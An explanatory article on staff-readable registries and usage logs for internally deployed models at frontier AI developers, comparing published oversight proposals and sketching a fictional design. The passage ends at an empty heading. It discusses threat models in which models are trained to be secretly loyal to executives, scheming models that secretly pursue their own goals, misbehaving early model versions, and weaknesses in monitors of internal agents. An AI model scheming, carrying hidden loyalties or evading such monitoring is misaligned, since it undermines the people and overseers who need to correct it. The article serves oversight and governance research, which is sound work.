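# Registries of internally deployed AI models and usage records open to staff at frontier AI developers

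## What internal deployment is and what a registry would record

A registry of internally deployed AI models lists the models that an AI developer's own staff can use, who may use each one, and for what. If the registry were open to staff, employees or representatives they choose could read it and inspect records of how colleagues have used the models. The idea concerns frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them to customers, and they never release some models at all.

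Registries are meant to address secrecy inside the company. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned that employees might misuse a model internally. It also doubted that the public would want a handful of people secretly choosing how such powerful systems are used. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how access could narrow to one project team, to the executives and the board, or to the chief executive alone. A small group could then use a powerful model for its own ends while most of their colleagues did not know that the model existed or who was using it. Stix and colleagues present this scenario as hypothetical.

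There is no public record of a frontier developer keeping a registry or usage records of this kind open to its staff. A repeat search of research papers for such a scheme found *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which both deal mainly with what regulators and the public can learn about internal models. A company could run such a scheme without announcing it.

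### How an internal model can differ from the released one

Internal deployment means making a model available for use inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company also releases it. Deployment comes after development, and Kwon and Casper say it begins when a system starts doing useful work. By their definition, a half-trained model is still in development, while a model that reviews the company's code counts as deployed even if customers don't know it exists.

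The internal model is often newer and stronger than the public one. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the usual head start at weeks or months. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an early version was first released for widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, exactly six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The full head start was slightly longer, because a small testing group had the model during a 24-hour safety review before the wider internal launch. Even in April, Anthropic held back general release and gave access only to a limited set of partner organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic describes the model as widely used and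 popular with staff, so the case shows how long outsiders can be unaware of a model but is not evidence that colleagues are kept unaware.

The figure usually quoted for GPT-4's period of internal deployment before its launch in March 2023 is six months. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, though it also dates preparations from early August. Stix and colleagues interpret this as six months of internal availability, and Delaney and colleagues as roughly six months of internal use and testing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, says the company used the model internally for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but doesn't say when that use began. Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long OpenAI worked on GPT-4 before releasing it, but it doesn't measure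 how long staff had used the model for work such as sales.

Delaney and colleagues think the gap has shrunk since then, and cite three weeks of testing for GPT-5. That evidence is thin, as they partly concede in a footnote, because three weeks is how long METR, an outside tester, had access, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. There are also reasons to expect the gap to widen again. A company whose model can do the work of AI researchers may earn more by keeping it than by selling it to competitors. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, from which Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep every model it builds before then internal.

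Internal models may also refuse fewer requests. Developers train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, and usually add filters. A helpful-only model lacks that training and complies with whatever the user asks. Kwon and Casper write that frontier companies often use such models for research, where refusals are mostly a nuisance and the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. Anthropic confirms that it used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, without any safeguards, in some of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers learn very little from a refusal if they want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But the same version would also comply with an employee who wanted to do harm. METR's milder example is that an image model without refusal training, watermarks or prompt filters can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene,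 and that people who do not know such a model exists will be too trusting of what they see.

Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, so a company that wants the most out of its internal models has a commercial reason to weaken their safeguards. It also has less reason to worry about its reputation, since customers don't see these models.

Kwon and Casper list permissions that an internal system may have and a customer's chatbot does not: reading the company's private code, writing to its experimental code, launching training runs and calling on other AI systems. Staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who rewrites it to tell the model always to act in that employee's own interest.

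It is hard to say how much of this happens in practice. Stix and colleagues called their account speculative, and wrote in April 2025 that there was no public evidence on what internal systems could access. Anthropic has since published some evidence about its own systems. Its staff ran Mythos Preview through coding agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review because it feared the model might do damage when interacting with its infrastructure.

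### Which models belong on the list

The length of a registry of "internally deployed models" depends on how the term is defined, and published definitions differ. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock and colleagues reject this definition. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the company's own AI research, development or infrastructure. These tasks are AI research, machine learning engineering, making training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems that support this work. Most of Charnock and colleagues' concerns apply whether or not the public can also buy the model. A publicly available model that writes its successor's training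 code deserves as much scrutiny as a secret one that does the same.

Delaney and colleagues use an intermediate definition of internal deployment, which covers unreleased models and also released ones if the internal version has greater capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

Some invented cases show where the definitions part ways.

| Case | Exclusive use (Stix and colleagues) | Unreleased or enhanced (Delaney and colleagues) | Privileged tasks (Charnock and colleagues) |
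|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that writes training code | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Unreleased model that only the sales team uses | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Public model with special access to the company's training code | Probably not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Public model, unchanged, that produces training data | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Public model, unchanged, that drafts sales emails | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

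The "probably" is there because Stix and colleagues write about systems, meaning a model plus such things as its prompts and the databases it can search. Arguably, a public model connected to private code is a new system that only the developer has. Charnock and colleagues read the definition more narrowly.

Under the exclusive definition, a model would leave the registry on the day outsiders gained access. On a strict reading, this would have happened to Mythos Preview on 7 April, when partner organisations gained access, although nothing had changed for the staff using it. The privileged-task definition avoids that problem, but it would miss an unreleased model that a few executives used only for, say, business strategy or political advice. Charnock and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to matter because a company will very probably use any unreleased model for privileged tasks too.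 But if the concern is a small group with a private model, a registry should catch this case. The safest registry for staff to read would combine the two definitions, listing every unreleased model, whatever its use, and every model used for privileged tasks.

A registry would also need a rule for what counts as one model. Anthropic's staff used several early versions of Mythos Preview before the final one, and the worst misbehaviour that Anthropic recorded came almost entirely from those early versions. Stix and colleagues mention that some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune models (train them further on new material), which produces offshoots that are hard to track. Delaney and colleagues let a developer report to regulators on only the riskiest of several similar models. That saves paperwork, but in a registry for colleagues it could leave out models they would want to know about,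 such as an offshoot that one team had tuned for itself.

### Four kinds of record

Discussions of "logging" internal AI use tend to conflate four things: the registry, the access list, the usage record and the content log. Charnock and colleagues, for instance, give "interaction logging" as an example of a safety measure that a developer might disclose, and Delaney and colleagues ask whether a developer logs all interactions. A company could answer yes whether it stored every word of every conversation or only names and times, which are very different arrangements for the employees concerned.

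Suppose a developer keeps a helpful-only version of an unreleased model for its biosecurity testers. A colleague who opened the registry would learn that this version exists, how long it has existed, which team may use it, for what purpose and with what permissions. The entry would reveal almost nothing about any individual unless the team is very small. Compiling the registry may still take some work. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost of reporting on internal models to lie in "constructing and reconciling an inventory", which suggests they do not assume that developers already have a tidy one. They also considered asking developers how many internal deployments are active at any time and how long each has run, but gave these questions lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That ranking makes sense for a regulator, but staff who have never heard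 of a model first need to know that it is running.

The registry's access list records who may use the model and under what conditions. In the invented case, it might show eleven testers and two executives. Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators approximate headcounts for each level of access, including the number of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. Charnock and colleagues ask for approximate numbers and seniority. Neither proposal calls for names. A list with names would reveal a person's role and how far the company trusts them, but not whether they had used the model, and the two executives may never have opened it.

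To check whether they did, staff would turn to the usage record, which lists who used the model, when, for what stated purpose and with how much compute (processing power). Signs of misuse might first appear here. If an executive whose stated purpose was "oversight" used more compute at weekends than all the testers together, a colleague could reasonably ask why. The stated purpose is only what the user typed in, though, so a dishonest user could enter something innocuous. The record also intrudes on honest users' privacy by revealing their working hours, pace and projects. Stix and colleagues point out that AI systems may themselves be users of an internal model, and possibly its only users. An entry that named only an AI agent would be of little help, so the record would also have to identify the person or team that started the agent.

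The content log is the stored text of what users asked and what the model answered or did. Only this log would show what the executive wanted from the model, but it would also reveal far more than the other records about everybody else. Stix and colleagues expect staff to use internal models for personal queries as well as work, so the log could hold medical questions alongside trade secrets and embarrassing drafts. At least one developer, Anthropic, evidently keeps such text for some time, because during the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview it replayed a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents to see how the new model would handle them. Staff could start checking on colleagues with much less information, because a developer can open the registry and the usage record to them while keeping the content log closed.

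## The published proposals and the case for letting staff see

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, comes close to recommending that developers open their usage records to staff. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar want AI developers to be open about who uses their AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. Ideally, the public would have this information. Where publication would endanger national security, help people misuse the systems or give away trade secrets, they think it essential that several trusted groups still receive it: "a significant number of employees at the AI project", officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

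The paper warns that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. The systems it describes would be far more capable than those of 2025 and could outdo the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. A head of state could use such systems to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The leaders of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, or keep the most powerful ones for their own use. Usage records matter most for secret loyalties and exclusive access, because both would probably begin inside the company that trains the models.

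### What each proposal would record, and for whom

The "significant number" in Forethought's recommendation could mean fifty people or most of the company. The recommendation doesn't specify who would choose these employees, or whether they would see entries that name their colleagues or only an occasional summary. A standing record that staff can consult at any time is therefore one way to carry out the proposal, and a quarterly briefing might be another.

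Separately, Forethought wants companies to log activity and later review it alongside information about each user's role and duties. Some misuse only shows up over many sessions, so a filter that checks one request at a time would miss it. Forethought presents this review as a backstop to the model's own refusals and to real-time monitoring, and doesn't say that ordinary employees should carry it out.

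Stix and colleagues propose a much more restrictive system, in which each developer writes an internal usage policy that grants access to models on a need-to-know basis. Staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, might have full access to a powerful model, while product and sales teams might have little or none. A new Internal Deployment Team would do the technical work, including testing models and finding out what staff had started using them for. A new Overseeing Board, which could be an external body or a team inside a government agency, would make the final decisions.

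Most of the records would go to the board. It could review usage every day and audit people's permissions after a near miss. Its dashboards would track usage patterns, and software modelled on the controls at financial trading desks would flag anything unusual. Stix and colleagues also want record-keeping good enough for a later audit, perhaps by inspectors who work on site, as they do at nuclear plants.

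Employees would receive much less, and only if they already had access to the model. They would see the usage policy and the model's system card, which describes what the model can do and what safety work the company has done on it. Stix and colleagues want people who work with a powerful model every day to understand its capabilities and how the company plans to fit it into their work. Employees would also learn from the usage policy who else may use the model and under what restrictions, which Stix and colleagues expect to help with early warning. An engineer with access could learn that the chief executive is allowed to use the model, but not whether he has.

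Charnock et al. and Delaney et al. write mainly for readers outside the company. Charnock et al. want companies to disclose roughly how many employees have access to a model and how senior they are, so that outsiders can judge how concentrated control over it is. They would tell only regulators and other trusted third parties which employees have access, and information about who has access isn't among the four disclosures they would prioritize. They mention that more openness would also reassure some insiders, namely board members and safety teams.

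Delaney and colleagues propose separate headcounts for people who can send requests to a model, people who can fine-tune it, and people who can access its weights, the files of numbers that make up the model. They would put these counts in a confidential annex for regulators, along with details of how the company vets and monitors its staff. They consider their reporting on misbehaviour by the models more suitable for a public summary. If a company followed this advice, its employees might read in the public summary that an internal model had tried to do something it shouldn't, but they could not find out from the company's reporting how many colleagues could use a helpful-only version of it.

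The table sets out who would be able to read each kind of record under the four proposals.

| Record | Forethought | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What internal models can do | Many employees, officials, legislators, experts | Staff with access; a government agency in some cases | The public in outline; regulators and trusted outsiders in detail | Regulators; the public in summary |
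| Who may use them | No separate list | Staff with access; a government agency in some cases | The public in rough numbers; trusted outsiders in detail | Mainly regulators, as headcounts |
| Who has used them, and for what | Many employees, officials, legislators, experts | Overseeing Board | Kinds of task only, with no users | Kinds of task only, with no users |
| Text of requests and answers | Company reviewers, not specified | Overseeing Board | No readers; the developer says whether it logs | No readers; the developer says whether it logs |

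Only Forethought's proposal would let employees who are not on an oversight body find out who had actually used a model.

Other writers on internal models have proposed different remedies. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that companies log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up anything worrying. Its example is a model that is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals, so the logs would help detect misconduct by the AI as well as by the person using it. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* proposes that once a developer uses a model internally, it must also provide the model to researchers at rival developers. That would address exclusive access more directly than any record could, but the rivals would learn only what the model can do, not what the developer's executives had been asking it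 for.

### How records might prevent misuse

The case for employees as readers draws on several of these works, though none of them lays it out in full. It can be put in four steps:

1. Someone who misuses an internal model leaves an entry in a record.
2. A colleague reads the entry and realises that something is wrong.
3. The colleague objects, refuses to help, or reports it to someone who can intervene.
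4. People who expect this to happen are less likely to misuse the model.

Recording misuse is partly a technical problem. Forethought suggests that a developer could make models without guardrails available only through an interface that logs every use, or could require several people to approve access. Fine-tuning is harder to track because technical staff routinely fine-tune models for research, and any of these runs could produce a version that ignores the original rules. Stix and colleagues think that, at a minimum, no employee should be able to do a large fine-tuning run unmonitored.

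Large-scale use of a model needs a lot of compute, which may be harder to hide than the purpose of a run. If staff could compare the compute used in recorded runs with the company's total, they might notice that some was unaccounted for. On the AXRP podcast (*46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), Davidson made the related point that people who worry about misbehaving AI look for rogue copies of a model, whereas he would worry more about the supposedly legitimate uses. Monitoring large uses of compute would help with both.

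Recognising misuse is harder than recording it. Forethought admits that some of the activity involved in a coup looks like lawful work. Lobbying is legal, and a security team looks for software flaws in the same way whether it means to fix them or exploit them. If one in a thousand users is misusing a model and an automatic check wrongly flags 2% of honest users, a reviewer has about twenty false alarms to clear for every real case.

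Colleagues have an advantage over regulators here. A regulator who sees a large block of compute labelled "AI research" can't easily tell whether that research exists. An engineer in the department may know straight away that no project there needs that much. Forethought wants reviewers to have information about users' roles for much the same reason, and colleagues already know a lot of it. But they also share the company's habits and may be too ready to assume that a senior person has a good reason.

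Davidson argues that the risk of detection could deter a company's leaders from training a secret loyalty into a model. They would not know what tests outsiders might run on it, or whether some of their own employees would test for such a loyalty with better tools. They also could not be sure of deleting every record of the training data. If the company kept a copy of the model, someone might find the loyalty five years later with a method that did not exist during training. Davidson thinks that for much of the period in which AI is rapidly improving itself, a plotter who weighed these risks would conclude that "you might get caught".

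This reasoning holds as long as the plotters can't tell whether someone will look, even if the records are incomplete and the readers aren't especially alert. But Davidson is talking about records of training data and tests on models, so applying it to records of who used a model is an inference. It seems reasonable, since a person who has to use the company's models to plan something would be just as unsure who might read the entry.

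Deterrence works much less well against people who act openly. Davidson contrasts the plotters in a company with a president who takes control of military AI systems in plain sight and claims a legitimate reason at every stage. Such a president has hidden nothing and so does not fear exposure. A chief executive could do something similar by recording hours of work with an unreleased model under "strategy". Colleagues could object only if the company had a rule about what executives may use the model for, so a usage record needs an accompanying internal usage policy.

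Deterrence also depends on how much the person stands to gain. If G is the gain from successful misuse, L is the loss from being stopped, and p is the chance of being stopped, misuse is worth attempting when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. A scheme therefore deters only if p is at least G/(G + L). An employee who wants to use a restricted model for a side business might value that at a quarter of what he would lose with his job, so a 20% chance of being stopped would deter him. Someone who values the gain at nine times the possible loss would go ahead unless the chance was at least 90%, which no record is likely to achieve. Usage records should therefore deter everyday misuse better than a determined attempt to seize power.

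They may still help with the more serious case by discouraging the small steps that lead up to it. Davidson thinks company leaders will quite likely use AI to increase their influence somewhat, but might not go as far as training a secret loyalty into it. He puts the overall chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". Forethought adds that leaders might only consider seizing power if they saw a clear opportunity. If so, a record that makes the early steps awkward could matter, even though it would never stop someone already determined to seize power.

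There is little direct evidence on this. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by Vinten and colleagues (2005) that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. But doing ordinary work more carefully is very different from giving up a plot, and a dishonest employee who expects an audit may just hide things more carefully.

### Leaks and malicious insiders

Anyone given access to the records could leak or exploit them. Delaney and colleagues keep their insider-threat annex confidential because the details could serve as a "roadmap for malicious insiders". They note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems. The insiders they consider include people working for foreign governments. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security standard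 at the time could not defend against sophisticated insiders. A developer that opened its registry to all staff would therefore have to assume that a spy might read it.

An access list would be especially useful to a spy because it would show which employees could reach a helpful-only model and were therefore worth bribing or blackmailing. A competitor would be more interested in the registry. Charnock and colleagues warn that information about internal models could reveal a new training run long before release, and that news of a rival moving compute to internal use could push other companies to speed up their own work. Stix and colleagues would give the public only high-level information, partly to avoid that kind of race, but a leaked staff registry would have the same effect as a published one.

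When developers decide what to redact from public reports, Delaney and colleagues want them to consider that misbehaving AI systems could read those reports. The problem is more immediate for an internal registry, because coding agents often work with the same files as the employees who run them. Unless the company took steps to prevent it, a registry open to all staff could also be open to the models it lists.

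The best reply is that employees can know about a model without being able to use it or knowing how the company guards it. Most of the information Delaney and colleagues want to protect is about defences: the criteria for access, the monitoring methods and the vetting of staff. An employee doesn't need any of this to know whether the chief executive has a private model. Charnock and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A company can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour without revealing specific weaknesses, but it often can't do the same for particular safeguards such as monitors.

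The same reply deals with part of the conflict between openness and siloing, which means keeping teams from seeing each other's work. Davidson told AXRP that he favours siloing because it makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. If the team that trains a model's values can read the code of the team that tests for hidden loyalties, it can teach the model to pass the tests. A registry could record that a test took place and who ran it without giving the training team the code.

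Secrecy about defences also has a drawback, because people can't report weaknesses in a system they aren't allowed to see. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But Rein was a single outsider working by arrangement with the company, so his success supports giving records to a few carefully chosen people more than it supports giving them to everyone.

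The figures below are invented to illustrate how the benefits and risks might grow as more staff can see the records. They assume that each reader independently has a 2% chance of noticing a particular case of misuse and a 0.1% chance of leaking the records.

| Readers | Chance that at least one notices | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

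On these assumptions, going from five readers to fifty looks worthwhile, but going on to two hundred is more doubtful. The benefits would probably level off sooner than the assumptions imply, because readers with similar jobs will miss the same things and people in a large group may assume that somebody else is checking. A few dozen readers from different parts of the company, or a smaller number of staff representatives with time set aside for the job, might well do better than open access for thousands.

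Forethought accepts that sharing dangerous capabilities too widely could let them reach terrorists or foreign adversaries. It still recommends strongly against leaving such capabilities with a single actor, because it thinks the risk of a coup is highest in that case. How many staff should be able to read the records is a matter of judgement, since there are no published figures on how often staff at these companies leak or notice misuse.

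### Whether staff could do anything about it

Davidson says there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies in practice, and an employee who finds a problem in the records and complains to the person responsible may achieve nothing. *Researchers united*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that some people have resigned from AI developers because they couldn't change their company's direction, and that others will take their place, often with similar ideas. If every employee who objects to an entry in the usage record resigns, the company could be left with staff who raise no objections.

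The Brookings essay replies that AI researchers are highly valued and could achieve much more together than alone. They could organise, as tech workers at Amazon and Google have at times done, or press for an elected representative on the company's board. The essay also says that workers have barely used this power so far, so it can offer little evidence that they will. Records would at least give them something specific to organise around. If one executive had used a fifth of the company's spare compute last month, for example, staff could question that more easily than they could complain about secrecy in general.

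Davidson's account of military coups suggests another way shared records could help. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that coups succeed when soldiers come to believe that everyone else has already accepted the new leader. A plotter might call the senior officers together, announce that they have all agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody speaks up, each officer concludes that the others support it. A small part of an army can win this way even if most soldiers want it to lose.

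Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in a company. An engineer who comes across a suspicious project may keep quiet because she assumes everyone else knows about it and approves. If the project's entry is open to all her colleagues, she knows that they can see it too, and she can raise it with them. That benefit disappears if the company takes the strictest precaution against leaks, which is to show the records to a few people separately and forbid them to discuss what they read. A reasonable compromise would be to show the records to staff representatives who meet as a group and may discuss them among themselves.

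Staff who read these records also need somewhere to take a complaint. Stix and colleagues propose an anonymous reporting platform run by an independent third party, which would pass reports to the Overseeing Board and, where necessary, to government agencies. They would forbid retaliation, including demotions and reassignments. An internal channel can be much weaker. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf, and called this a major conflict of interest. Legal protection for people who report misuse also matters, but it helps only once they know there is something to report.

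Refusing to help may be a stronger response than reporting while the company still depends on its staff. A chief executive who wants to train a secret loyalty into a model needs people to write the code, prepare the data and run the tests, unless AI systems can do all of it. Davidson told AXRP that employees are part of the wider society and talk about really notable things, so a company that asked all its staff to keep quiet about a coup would fail to keep it secret. That is plausible for something as extreme as a coup, but it is less clear that staff would refuse to help with a private model whose stated purpose was business strategy, or that they would agree on which requests to refuse.

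### Leaders who switch the records off

The people whom a usage record is most needed to restrain can often abolish it. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its recommended safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. A leader can't remove some of them alone, such as government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. Others become harder to remove once a company has set them up efficiently and explained convincingly why they exist. The safeguards may also keep a tempting opportunity from arising.

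The point about outside oversight lends little support to a voluntary staff registry, because the chief executive can close it with an email. The registry would be more durable if the company had promised it in a government contract or a collective agreement, or if the law required it. Stix and colleagues' Overseeing Board would also be harder to bypass if it sat outside the company than if the chief executive could dismiss its members.

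Forethought warns that safeguards that slow people down are less likely to survive pressure, and a leader who wants to remove them can point to the lost productivity. An automatic record of who used which model takes users very little time, but a scheme that made engineers write a paragraph of justification before each session would give the chief executive a popular reason to scrap it.

Shutting down the registry would also alert employees. If they had consulted it every week for two years, many would want to know why it had disappeared. A careful leader who wanted to hide a project would therefore probably keep the registry running but exempt that project on security grounds, or delay its entries by six months, so that the registry looked normal without the important part.

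Staff reading a registry can't easily tell when an entry is missing. Charnock and colleagues see the same problem with reports to outsiders, which are hard to verify without access to the internal models and the systems around them. Forethought proposes giving independent auditors enough access to check that the information a company shares is accurate and that its redactions are appropriate. An auditor could, for example, compare the registry with the actual use of compute and tell staff whether the two matched, without revealing what any secret project was for. Staff access would then depend on a second safeguard, but a leader trying to hide a project would have to deceive the auditors as well as the staff.

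Leaders would also need a reason to agree to any of this. Forethought argues that even very powerful people have good reason to want protection against coups if they don't know who will be in a position to stage one. A chief executive may trust himself with a private model but still worry about his deputy, his successor or the head of a rival company. That might persuade him to accept the records early on, when no one knows who they will constrain. The argument would be much less persuasive to a leader who was already planning a coup.

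### A company with fewer people to look

Automation could undermine the case for letting staff see usage records, because it removes the staff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models then pass the loyalty on to their successors. No other human needs to know. Even if a usage record listed every step accurately, there might be no employees left to read it.

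Forethought's later post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the same danger in the civil service, where nobody is left to refuse or delay an unlawful order once AI does the work. The parallel with a company isn't exact, since officials have legal duties that engineers usually don't. But both organisations lose the same protection when a leader no longer needs other people's cooperation and no longer has to tell them anything about what is going on.

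Forethought's main reply is that companies should deliberately preserve employees' influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, and should have different human teams control different stages of the process. This would keep some staff who understand the records they read. It would also be expensive, and a company racing its competitors might be reluctant to pay people mainly to watch AI development.

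AI systems could do some of the monitoring. Forethought suggests setting them up to alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup, which it calls "AI whistleblowing". Unlike a human reviewer, such a system could check every request as it came in. But this would not help if a plotter used a helpful-only version that lacked this training, or if the model was already secretly loyal to them. Davidson proposes that two developers' AI systems could audit each other for secret loyalties, since the two are unlikely to be loyal to the same person. A competitor's model could perhaps read usage records in the same way, but the developer would have to give it access to them.

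Outside readers would become more important as the workforce shrank. That may be one advantage of Forethought's list of recipients, which includes legislators and auditors as well as employees, over a scheme that relied on staff alone. But Delaney and colleagues caution that reports are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them, and an outsider who had never worked with the company's engineers would lack the inside knowledge that made colleagues good readers.

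Davidson expects secret loyalties to become technically possible before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own, and he thinks plotters would face a real risk of discovery for much of the time that AI is improving itself. During that period, there may still be enough employees to notice something odd, and the company may still depend on them enough for a refusal to matter. Employees would be in a much better position to demand access to the records then than after the company had learned to manage without its staff.

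## How a registry and usage record open to staff could work

The published proposals leave most practical details open, including what an entry would contain and who would have to respond when a reader objected to one. A fictional company, Tarnfield, illustrates one possible design, which borrows several parts from published work. Tarnfield has 3,000 staff and 40 internally deployed models, one of which is a helpful-only model with 12 permitted users. Employees and their AI agents start about 15 model sessions per employee each working day, or roughly a million a month.

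### What Tarnfield writes down

This is the registry entry for the helpful-only model, Heron-4-H. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron-4-H |
| Parent model | Heron-4 (unreleased) |
| Fingerprint of the weights | 7c41…e9 |
| Safeguards removed | Refusal training; filter on answers about biology |
| Safeguards kept | Logging of every request; no internet connection |
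| Owner | Head of biosecurity testing |
| Approvers | Head of security; chair of the safety committee |
| Permitted users | 12: ten biosecurity testers, one test engineer, the chief scientist |
| Permitted purposes | P1: testing for dangerous biological capabilities. P2: testing new filters |
| Tools | Offline library of papers; isolated machine for running code |
| Compute limit | 400 GPU-hours a week |
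| Start date | 4 May |
| Expiry date | 30 June, when the owner deletes the weights |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and checking it regularly. In a registry, the fingerprint would also stop an engineer from running a different model under an approved name. The expiry date follows Forethought's suggestion that developers could make models without guardrails only for particular tests and perhaps delete them afterwards.

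*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries that would record a model's size, architecture, training data and training compute for governments. Tarnfield leaves these details out because a colleague doesn't need them to ask who is using a model, and a competitor would find them valuable. It still follows the paper's principle that a registry should collect only what its purpose requires.

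Each session then produces a usage record. On 12 May, one of the testers had an AI agent run a set of tests on Heron-4-H:

| Field | Usage record 612,408 |
|---|---|
| Responsible person | Employee 2217, biosecurity tester |
| Agent | test-runner-3 |
| Started from | Record 612,395 (the tester's own session) |
| Model and fingerprint | Heron-4-H, 7c41…e9 |
| Start and end | 12 May, 14:03 to 16:48 |
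| Stated purpose | P1, test plan 88 |
| Permission | No. 5531, valid until 30 June |
| Requests | 1,140 |
| Compute | 22 GPU-hours |
| Tools used | Isolated machine |
| Content log | Fingerprint of the encrypted text |

The record contains none of the text. A reader can compare the record with the registry entry field by field to check, for example, that P1 is a permitted purpose and that the permission was still valid.

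### Who can read it

Tarnfield has three levels of reader. Its 30 staff representatives come from different departments, and its security investigators are four full-time specialists.

| | All staff | Staff representatives | Security investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry for Heron-4-H | Yes, with users' roles | Yes, with users' roles | Yes, with users' names |
| Heron-4-H sessions in May | Total sessions and compute for each purpose | Every record | Every record |
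| Usage record 612,408 | No | Yes, with a code instead of the employee number | Yes, with the tester's name |
| Text of the session | No | No | Only for an open case, with a second person's approval |
| Investigators' own searches | Monthly total | Every search | Every search |

The monthly totals are of some use to ordinary staff. A tester who knew that her team had been short of work in May could see that somebody had used 900 GPU-hours for "testing" that month. Representatives could then look at the individual sessions. They see codes instead of most names, to protect privacy, but Tarnfield shows them the names of its 20 most senior managers. Otherwise the chief scientist, whom colleagues most need to be able to question, would appear only as a code among the twelve users.

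The investigators are a weak point because they work for the head of security, who approved the model. Any case about an executive or someone who approved a model therefore goes to an outside auditor with the same access as the investigators.

### From sign-in to answer

The tester signs in with her staff account and a physical security key. Every request to an internal model passes through a gateway, a server that checks whether she is on the access list and whether her permission is still valid. Stix and colleagues list expiring permissions among the measures developers could borrow from ordinary IT security. For Heron-4-H, she must also enter one of the two permitted purposes and a test plan number. For most other models, the gateway copies the purpose from the project she is working on.

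The gateway fills in the rest of the record automatically. Much of the necessary software already exists. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, reports that four vendors return with every request a count of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Tarnfield has to add the person, the purpose and the permission.

The gateway sends the finished record to a log server run by a different team from the one that runs the models. The session text goes to the content log in encrypted form. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that gives every event its own key, so an investigator who needs three events out of a thousand can read only those three. This protects colleagues from an investigator who wants to look further, but whoever holds the master key can still read every event.

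In early June, a staff representative searches for Heron-4-H sessions that used more than 20 GPU-hours and finds record 612,408, for which test plan 88 had estimated five GPU-hours. She files a challenge, and the model's owner has five working days to reply. He answers that the isolated machine crashed three times and the agent had to start again, and he attaches the results files. She can close the case if the times in the files match the record, or ask an investigator to read the session's text if they don't.

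The log server adds the challenge and the answer as new entries and leaves the original record unchanged. Later readers can then see that someone raised the challenge and judge whether the answer was adequate.

A broader challenge needs more preparation. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that before anyone examines the evidence, a claim should specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "We use Heron-4-H responsibly" is too vague to meet this standard. "Every Heron-4-H session in May served a purpose permitted by version 3 of the usage policy" would meet it if Tarnfield also specified the records and the rule for reaching a verdict.

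One clear violation contradicts that claim. To support it, an auditor would need evidence that the records cover every session and that every session complied. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao would have the auditor call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. Then neither Tarnfield nor its staff can treat a lost log as proof that they are right.

### When the user is an AI agent

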